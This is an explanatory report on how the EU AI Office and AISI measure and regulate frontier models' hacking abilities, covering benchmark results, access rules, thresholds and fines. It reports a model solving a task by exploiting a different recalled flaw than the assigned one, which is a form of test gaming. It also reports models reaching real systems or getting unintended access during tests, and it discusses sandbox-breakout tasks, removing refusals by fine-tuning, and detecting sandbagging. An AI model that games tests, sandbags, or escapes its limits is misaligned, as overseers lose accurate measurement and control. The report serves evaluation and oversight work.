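In AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, teams tested two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. The purpose was to learn how to test agents, not to find out how dangerous the two models were. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the token limit, to see how much the score changed.

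The measured capability depended most on the choice of benchmark. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Model E succeeded in 67.5% of Intercode attempts but only 10.5% of Cybench attempts, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million made almost no difference. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it didn't solve more tasks with the extra tokens because it was repeating itself without making progress. Model F tended to stop early instead.

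Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, solving each in some of its ten attempts and failing it in others. A single attempt would therefore have been a poor guide to its performance on more than half of the benchmark. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Other changes had less effect than the teams expected. When they took away one of the models' main tools, the models usually found another way to run the same commands, though they used many more tokens. More elaborate instructions slightly lowered the scores. Seah and colleagues report that a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened the performance of Model E but not Model F. AISI's summary reports that it worsened Model F but not Model E, so one of the two accounts must have swapped the labels.

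The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests, such as missing files. The models ran into these on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. If a model failed 90 out of 100 tasks and met a fault in 40% of those, faults may have contributed to 36 of its failures. The tasks could still be solved by other routes, but a low score isn't reliable evidence of low capability until somebody has read the transcripts.

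The network drew three practical lessons:

- Try different settings on a few tasks first, to find what suits each model.
- Set the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping.
- Check that the model has everything it needs to complete every task.

The numbers from this exercise are now more outdated than its lessons. In 2025, the models stopped improving before 1 million tokens. Less than a year later, AISI found that much stronger models were still improving at 100 million. If the AI Office had kept the 2025 limit, it would have badly underestimated them. The exercise also covered only two models and a few variations, and the participants warned that its statistical power was limited.

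The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As of November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* had found no further published exercises.

### What the models of 2026 can do

In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones. In a later AISI comparison reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% at expert level and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

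GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Its results, from OpenAI, Irregular and AISI, show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on almost everything:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (understanding programs without source code), within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of restricted environments and similar tasks) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
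| CyScenarioBench (long attacks), average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks, average success rate | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy (AISI's hardest range) | never solved | 11 of 11 completed runs |

The FrontierCyber row is probably the most informative, because the targets were real and an outside company ran the test. While attempting the challenges, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. The browser flaw was less serious than it sounds, because a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that one of the browser's protective layers was switched off for the test.

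Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions don't seem to match very well how hard the challenges are for AI models. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" category, although seven failures are too few to rule out a success rate of about a third.

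AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. It used a cyber range called Zero Energy, which it spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its median solve took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

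Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, but that hardly matters for an attacker. The cost and the method are more striking than the success rate. For the first time in its cyber ranges, AISI saw models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools. However, the models accidentally had extra access, which is a reason for caution about these results.

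### Tests that strong models have outgrown

Every strong model now gets nearly full marks on most of the older cyber tests, so these tests can no longer show which model is better or how fast models are improving. All the leading models have solved AISI's basic puzzles since at least February 2026. For the same reason, OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, another benchmark it used for earlier models.

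Newer tests are also becoming too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Part of that score may come from memory. In one task, the model could not exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, so it recalled a different, published flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Such a benchmark has to be rebuilt for every generation of models, since later models may have been trained on descriptions of the flaws.

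AISI also has difficulty measuring progress over time. It times human experts on hacking tasks, or asks experts to estimate how long the tasks would take, and then finds the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that was a task that takes experts 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years.

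Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far ahead of this trend, but AISI couldn't say by how much. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that the calculation no longer worked. AISI needs harder tasks to measure further progress, and these take experts a long time to build and even longer to attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in December that it had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer".

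### Why a score is not a risk level

All of these scores describe what a model can do under test conditions, usually with its safeguards off, which differs from what an ordinary user gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, a big improvement on Sol's 59%. But the refusal rate doesn't translate directly into a level of risk. Attackers can try again, and if each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten different ones would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI has further protections, including filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, and a single answer is rarely enough for an attack.

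It also matters who can use a model's abilities. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's benchmark results in *Path to Astra* show only what the model can do for people with that access. Criminals would have to get past the vetting or take over the account of someone who had passed it.

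The risk from a model also depends on what attackers could use instead. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matches an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. It may still be more useful to a criminal, because nobody controls access to it. Its release also means that a new model no better at hacking adds little to what attackers already have, though a model with the same score would have added a great deal a year earlier.

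Finally, the score leaves out defenders, because no security team reacts to the attack in the ranges described here. If a model could complete a 32-step attack every time without defenders, but each step had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that made somebody shut the attack down, it would succeed only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). The evasion row in the table shows that Astra hardly improved at evasion, though it improved greatly at breaking in, so organisations that watch their networks closely may be safer than the other scores suggest. Even with a 19% success rate, however, attackers with a thousand targets would break into about 190 of them. AISI is working on ranges with active defences, which should make estimates of the effect of defenders less speculative.

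### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

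Neither condition sets a numerical threshold. OpenAI concluded from benchmarks, its own experts' tests and Irregular's results that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. As a result, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

The evidence for that conclusion is good but not entirely consistent. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and AISI considers its own results to support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The difference may come from elicitation, since OpenAI gave the model web access and dozens of copies of itself, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The companies may also define "hardened" differently. It is also unclear whether two published targets count as "many".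 But OpenAI's admission is more credible because the company had reason to avoid a rating that would delay its own product.

Other laboratories have approached cyber thresholds differently. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defined its critical level for cyber by the additional harm a model could cause, and set a lower "alert threshold" to trigger closer examination before a model reached that level. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy set a formal threshold for biological weapons but not for cyber operations, which it treated as something to investigate and monitor. Under these policies, the same test results could have led one company to delay a release and another to monitor further. Companies revise these policies often, so the current versions may differ.

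The EU does not appear to have published its own threshold for hacking ability. The Code leaves each provider to define its own risk tiers, and the joint exercise produced advice on methods but no threshold.

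## How does the AI Office evaluate a model itself?

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a company's model itself to check whether the company complies with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand as much access as the company's own employees have and bring in outside experts to run the tests. As of early December 2026, no Article 92 evaluation is publicly known.

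### Monitoring and complaints

An evaluation would normally result from routine monitoring. Article 89 lets the AI Office take the steps it needs to check that providers comply with the Act and, if they signed it, the Code of Practice. The AI Office receives much of the evidence without requesting it, through notifications, Model Reports and incident reports.

Companies that build products on a model, called downstream providers, can also complain to the AI Office. Suppose a security firm builds a testing tool on Alder 2, the imaginary model with strong hacking skills, and finds that the tool sometimes attacks computers the firm never told it to attack. The firm can lodge a complaint that sets out the facts and the rule it thinks Alder, the model's provider, has broken. Article 89 gives this right only to downstream providers, so a hospital that criminals attacked with Alder 2 could still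 write to the AI Office but would have no formal right to complain under that article.

### Qualified alerts

Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can prompt the AI Office to evaluate a model by sending a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. This second kind of alert is mainly useful for models that nobody has classified yet, and it would normally lead to a designation.

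Any member can start preparing an alert, but the European Commission's rules for the panel require a simple majority of the members to approve it. With 60 members, at least 31 must agree, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. The panel may be able to make approval easier, because its rules of procedure can allow a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. Members also seem to do this work unpaid unless the AI Office has asked for it.

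The panel must hold another vote to get evidence from a provider. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to request documents, but a third of the members (20 of 60) must support the request, and the rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the provider sends. If the best evidence for an alert is in those documents, the other 57 members apparently have to vote without seeing it.

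After receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, ask for corrective measures or close the alert. The panel can therefore make the AI Office consider a risk, but can't make it test the model. If the AI Office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start once the panel supplies it. The AI Office has to inform the AI Board before it acts, and a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission. The rules don't expressly require the AI Office to publish the alert or give reasons for closing it.

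### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

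The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information. It can also start by reviewing what the company volunteers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

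The AI Office can settle some questions about a model's hacking skill by requesting information, without a new test. Suppose Alder reports that Alder 2 broke into a well-protected test network in 14% of runs. The AI Office could ask for the transcripts and settings. If these show that the model had made no progress for hours before each failed run ended, 14% is probably a fair result. If they show that Alder stopped every run after two hours while the model was still making progress, the true figure is probably higher, and somebody has to rerun the test without the limit to find out how much higher.

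### The two permitted purposes

Article 92, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces, permits evaluations for only two purposes. The first is to check whether a provider complies with the Act when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The AI Office therefore has to request information before it can test a model for compliance. An evaluation for this purpose can cover any general-purpose model.

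The other purpose is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. Here the AI Office can evaluate only models that pose systemic risk, but it doesn't have to request information first. The article mentions qualified alerts as a particular reason to investigate but doesn't require one, so the AI Office can also start an investigation on its own initiative. If criminals were already using Alder 2 against hospitals, this would be the faster route.

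The two purposes also lead to different questions. To check compliance, the AI Office would ask whether Alder tested its model properly and had adequate safeguards. To investigate the risk, it would ask how much damage Alder 2 could do. That may be a lot even if Alder followed every rule, for example because attackers might have built a much better hacking tool around the model after its release.

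If a small model is very good at hacking but falls below the compute threshold, the AI Office can check whether its provider meets the basic duties for all general-purpose models. But to investigate the model's systemic risk, the Office would first have to establish that the model qualifies as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board. The Board can't veto the evaluation, and the consultation has no set period. The AI Office can then hold another structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. For a hacking test, this dialogue could save weeks, because Alder's engineers already know which tools Alder 2 works best with. But Alder also learns from it that an evaluation is probably coming.

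The Commission can evaluate a model without first opening formal proceedings against its provider, so an evaluation does not in itself mean that the Commission suspects a breach.

### What the access decision must contain

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on providers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

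The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for compulsory access. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A Commission decision requiring access to a model must specify the technical means, tools, model components, conditions and time limit. Before the limit expires, the provider can ask for more time, but it must give reasons.

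The decision can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which could determine whether a cyber test is feasible. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 runs, all of them failures. If each run lasts 15 hours, the test takes 4,500 hours, or more than six months, with one run at a time, but less than two days with 100 runs at once. A provider that allowed only one run at a time could therefore delay the result by half a year without refusing anything. The regulation also has a general rule that providers must not impose technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation.

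It does not settle who pays for the computing, but the amounts are unlikely to matter much to a large company.

### What evaluators can learn from each kind of access

The regulation lists access through APIs, internal access, and access to source code, to model weights (the parameters), to the hosting infrastructure and to the system's state while the model is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. But the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission can't demand the weights just because they might be useful.

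The AI Act itself names only APIs and source code. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but can't extend it, so a provider might argue that the Commission has no right to the weights. But the Act also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools", which is probably broad enough to include the weights.

Suppose the AI Office tests Alder 2 on a simulated company network through the public API, with the same access as any customer (all the numbers here are invented). Alder 2 refuses nine requests in ten and breaks into the network in 14% of the remaining runs, so it succeeds in 1.4% of all attempts. That figure helps estimate what a casual attacker could do with a single try, but it understates the model's skill, because a determined attacker who found a reliable way around the refusals would succeed ten times as often.

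With internal access, the AI Office could test the version that Alder's own testers use, which has no refusals or filters. This version succeeds 14% of the time, the same rate as in Alder's report. The AI Office can compare the two versions to see how far Alder's case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards.

Source code could include the scaffold that Alder used to connect the model to hacking tools, and the program that scored the runs. With both, the AI Office could repeat Alder's test exactly and then change one thing at a time. If it removed the two-hour limit and the success rate rose to 22%, Alder 2 would be above the 20% threshold for Alder's own Tier 3, and Alder should have restricted the model's full hacking abilities to vetted defenders.

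Evaluators who have the model's weights can train it further. They might find that a few hours of training removes its refusals, which is the first thing someone who stole the weights would try. Further training can also expose sandbagging. If the success rate jumps from 14% to 50% after training on a handful of worked examples, the model probably had most of the skill already. The evaluators could also look at the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test, though such methods are still far from reliable.

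The AI Office could access a model's weights on the provider's computers instead of keeping a copy in Brussels. If Alder 2's weights take up 800 gigabytes, the AI Office would need at least ten H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to load its own copy. It would also have to protect that copy, and after the October 2026 attack on the Commission's own systems, providers would have good reason to object to handing one over. Working on the provider's computers avoids both problems but makes it easier for the provider to watch the evaluation.

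Access to the hosting infrastructure is most useful for testing the safeguards around a model. The AI Office could open 50 accounts, use them to attack the test network, and check Alder's server records to see how many accounts triggered an alarm and how long Alder's staff took to close those accounts. From outside, evaluators can't easily tell whether a filter or a person blocked a request. With access, they could also check whether European customers get the version described in the Model Report, and whether the weights are as well protected as Alder claims.

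Finally, evaluators who can inspect and modify the system's state can pause an attack halfway and change the information available to the model. Suppose Alder 2 almost always fails at step 12 of a 32-step attack. The evaluators could save its state just before that step and replay the step 50 times to find out whether the failures were bad luck. They could also give it the password it failed to find. If it then completes the remaining 20 steps in most runs, a criminal who can do step 12 by hand could use Alder 2 for the rest. An ordinary range test could miss this because it only counts completed attacks, and Alder 2 would score close to zero.

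### Access to a company's decisions

Even full access to the model would not show why a provider made certain choices. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access is necessary but not enough, because safety also depends on decisions about what counts as safe, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling providers how to make them.

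This objection is weaker for companies that signed the Code. They must explain in their Model Reports why the risk is acceptable and how they elicited the model's abilities, and the AI Office can use a request for information to ask for more. But a report written for a regulator usually makes the reasoning look tidier than it was. If Alder's engineers argued for a month about whether to lift the two-hour limit, the report might mention only that the limit existed.

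Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such teams might hear about that kind of disagreement while it was happening, whereas an Article 92 evaluation gives the AI Office access to a model but not to the company's meetings.

### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could record how the Commission uses the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

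Doing this makes sense for cyber tests because Alder would learn a great deal about the AI Office's private test network if it recorded every prompt and command. It could then train its next model to refuse those tasks, which would make the model look safer than it is. Even if Alder meant no harm, the logs might end up in its training data, and the AI Office could no longer tell whether the next model was better at hacking or remembered the test.

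But logs are also a safety measure. Providers use them to detect stolen credentials, and an attacker would want a version of Alder 2 with no refusals and no logs. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from several companies reached real computer systems, so someone has to monitor a model closely during hacking tests. If the provider can't, the evaluators will need their own logs and alarms.

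The provider also loses a way to check the evaluators' work. AISI gave two OpenAI models more access to a test network than it intended, and Alder would find it hard to spot a mistake like that without logs. The AI Office could record everything itself and share selected transcripts with Alder afterwards, but the regulation's rules on evaluations don't require it to.

### How the Commission chooses outside experts

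The AI Office has staff who could run a cyber test. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, Virkkunen says the AI safety unit has more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web reports that the unit that evaluates advanced models has 36. Even if they worked on nothing else, good tests would take time to build. AISI and SpecterOps spent five months on a single cyber range.

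The Commission can therefore appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It has three ways to find them:

- It can publish an open call with selection criteria. It can also use the call to set up a standing list, from which it can later pick experts without another selection procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel. If this could compromise an expert's independence in other work for the panel, somebody else has to take over that work.
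- It can use the EU's normal procurement procedures.

Experts must be independent of AI providers, declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. The Commission must assess their information security before it appoints them. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations they did for the Commission, and contracts with the provider or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

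These ties don't automatically disqualify anyone, which is probably sensible. Few people can test a model's hacking skills properly, and many of them work for the companies that build the models, so a strict ban on recent contracts with any provider could exclude much of the expertise. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026. A year earlier, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, had given one of two featured talks on cyber offence at an AI Office expert meeting, as Irregular (2025) reported. The European Commission acknowledged in July 2026 that most of the leading outside evaluators were based outside the EU, but the Commission could still appoint them because the regulation has no nationality requirement for experts.

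The 12 months are a minimum, and the Commission can look further back. If a consultant's contract with Alder ended 14 months before the evaluation, the Commission may consider it but doesn't have to. Experts must remain independent throughout their appointment, but little stops them from joining the provider afterwards, because the regulation has no rule about their next job. By contrast, the outside lawyers and technical experts who examine the Commission's files on a provider's behalf must report such moves for three years after the investigation.

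A provider can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations" that the expert does not meet the criteria. The evaluation can continue while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the provider right. (The regulation cites the wrong paragraph here, but the meaning is clear.) The Commission may also end the appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

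The regulation sets no scientific standards for the AI Office's evaluations. The Code requires tests to be valid and reproducible and to bring out the model's full abilities, but this applies only to providers' own tests. A provider would still challenge a badly run AI Office test if the Commission used it against the company.

### The €9.08 million technical assistance contract

The AI Office is also paying contractors to develop tests and other tools. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of the tender at €9.08 million, while licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing of the call from July 2025, has a slightly higher estimate of €9.33 million. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, broke the smaller figure down into six lots:

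| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar tasks for the contractors for the five risks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could lead to harm, write scenarios and propose thresholds. They then develop new tests that are private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing the risk. They also brief the AI Office on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques,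 and can run more complex studies on request, including adversarial tests and uplift studies.

The sixth lot covers the software and cloud infrastructure for running these tests, especially on agents. Without a common system, the AI Office might have to connect every new model to every test separately.

The thresholds could be the most important result for cyber offence, because providers currently set their own. If the AI Office's contractors concluded that a 20% success rate on a certain network should trigger strict safeguards, the AI Office could use that figure to question a provider that had chosen 80%. The figure would not be binding, but the provider would have to explain the difference.

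Private tests are valuable because developers can't train their models on them, even by accident, but outsiders can't check them for flaws. If the AI Office used a secret test to conclude that Alder 2 was dangerous, other researchers couldn't look for missing files or an unrealistic set-up, both of which have distorted published tests.

The cyber lot has the largest budget, but neither the contractor's name nor anything it has delivered appears to be public. The tender notice lists no winners. Some secrecy about the tests is necessary, but the contractor's name could be published without revealing the tests.

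More is known about two of the other lots. The non-profit research group FAR.AI announced in February that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years, with SecureBio and SaferAI (FAR.AI Staff, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). This was SecureBio's second major government contract of this kind, after one from the US government (SecureBio, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis leads the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. That work began in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028 (Technopolis Group, 2026, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*).

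If the cyber lot also runs for three years, its budget is about €670,000 a year. That may pay for a few specialists and some good tests. But if the contractor delivered a test as hard as AISI's Zero Energy in 2026, it would have to replace that test long before the contract ended.

FAR.AI's work for the Commission also includes assessments of frontier models, but a contractor's test is not automatically an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission would not need an access decision for FAR.AI to use a model through the public API, but it would need one to make a provider supply a version without safeguards. If it wanted FAR.AI to carry out the Article 92 evaluation, it would have to appoint FAR.AI as an independent expert.

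### Has the AI Office used this power?

The publicly known formal steps, such as those Mätzler describes, are requests for information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September 2026 that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could evaluate models and demand that providers reduce risks. He did not announce an evaluation.

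The regulation doesn't require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one may already have started. An evaluation would be hard to keep completely secret, because the provider would know about it and the AI Office would have had to consult the AI Board, which has a representative from each of the 27 member states.

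## What can the Commission order, and what can the provider contest?

The European Commission can order a company to comply with the AI Act, reduce the systemic risk from its model, or take it off the EU market. It can also fine the company, which can respond before the decision and challenge it in court afterward. These remedies work best when the company runs the model on its own servers, and do little once people have downloaded it.

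### The measures in Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the current wording of the power to order changes. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, the basic duties for all general-purpose models
- reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it at EU level
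- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request, so it is effectively an order.

The Commission's power to order compliance doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties to test a model and reduce its systemic risks. Suppose the AI Office concludes from documents alone that Alder, the imaginary provider, released Alder 2 with weak safeguards against hacking. The Commission could fine Alder for breaching Article 55, but it would apparently have to evaluate the model before ordering better safeguards. Read literally, Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation for withdrawal, so the Commission could take Alder 2 off the market on less evidence than it needs to order better safeguards. It would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, which would be hard if it hadn't tried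 a milder measure first.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not sufficient.

### Binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments during the dialogue to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

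Alder might offer to limit access to Alder 2's full hacking abilities to vetted defenders and to close accounts that resell access. Both sides could prefer this to a long dispute. The AI Office would get better safeguards without proving a breach, and Alder would avoid an official finding that it broke the law. Lawfare compares the procedure to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

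The consequences are less clear if Alder breaks its commitment. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings, but the Act doesn't list breaking a commitment as a ground for fining a model provider. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a measure under Article 93, or try to prove the original breach. The separate rules for AI systems, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*, expressly allow fines for breaking binding commitments.

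### How large can a fine be?

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, withheld information or gave misleading answers, failed to comply with a measure under Article 93, or failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

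| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The smallest company in the table could be fined 15% of its annual turnover. But these are maximums, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice.

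Refusing access to hide a serious breach would not reduce Alder's maximum fine. Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such provision. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, those figures apply to misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, which certify AI systems.

Some press reports wrongly put the maximum fine at 7% of turnover. A Reuters story in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), used that figure for the fines that could follow the Commission's requests for information to AI companies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the limit of 7% or €35 million applies to prohibited AI practices, such as social scoring. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the error makes the maximum look like €1.4 billion instead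 of €600 million. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot could still face a 7% fine if the chatbot engaged in a prohibited practice.

The Commission probably can't charge model providers a penalty for each day they fail to comply. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", but Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, noted that neither the Act nor the draft set out the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final regulation didn't set these out either. For AI systems, the Act allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. That would be about €2.7 million a day for the €20 billion company, and would reach €600 million after a little over seven months. A model provider that is slow to fix a dangerous fault doesn't face this growing cost, though the Commission can impose a larger fine for a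 longer breach.

### How proceedings work

The Commission has to open formal proceedings only if it may want to impose a fine. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, it can request information, evaluate a model and request measures without opening proceedings. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information by early December 2026, though it was reportedly preparing proceedings against both.

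Before fining Alder, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and consider its reply. Alder gets at least 21 days to reply and can write up to 50 pages, plus annexes for evidence such as test transcripts. It can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The draft regulation allowed 14 days. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

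Three weeks may be too short to dispute a hacking test result. If each run takes 15 hours, Alder can complete only 33 in that time if it does them one after another. It could do hundreds in parallel, but it would need a copy of the test, and its right to see the Commission's file does not cover internal documents, which may include the test. The AI Office has good reason to keep its test network secret, but Alder would find it hard to challenge a result it can't reproduce.

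### Who can see the evidence?

Alder can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential information removed. The other documents normally go unredacted to a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who work for Alder but may not tell it what the documents contain.

This protects other companies' secrets. If the Commission compared Alder 2's safeguards with a competitor's, Alder's outside experts could check the comparison without Alder learning how the competitor detects attackers. But Alder's own engineers, who know Alder 2 best, could not help with the secret parts. The outside experts have one week to ask for a version that Alder may read.

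The file might also reveal who complained about Alder. Uuk warned that a company that complains about the provider of a model it depends on could lose access or face higher prices. He wanted the regulation to treat complainants' identities as confidential. The final version protects "other confidential information" but doesn't mention complainants' identities.

### Closing a case, time limits and appeals

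If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. It can reopen them later, for example because the provider gave it misleading information or because the systemic risk has changed significantly. CCIA Europe had wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence.

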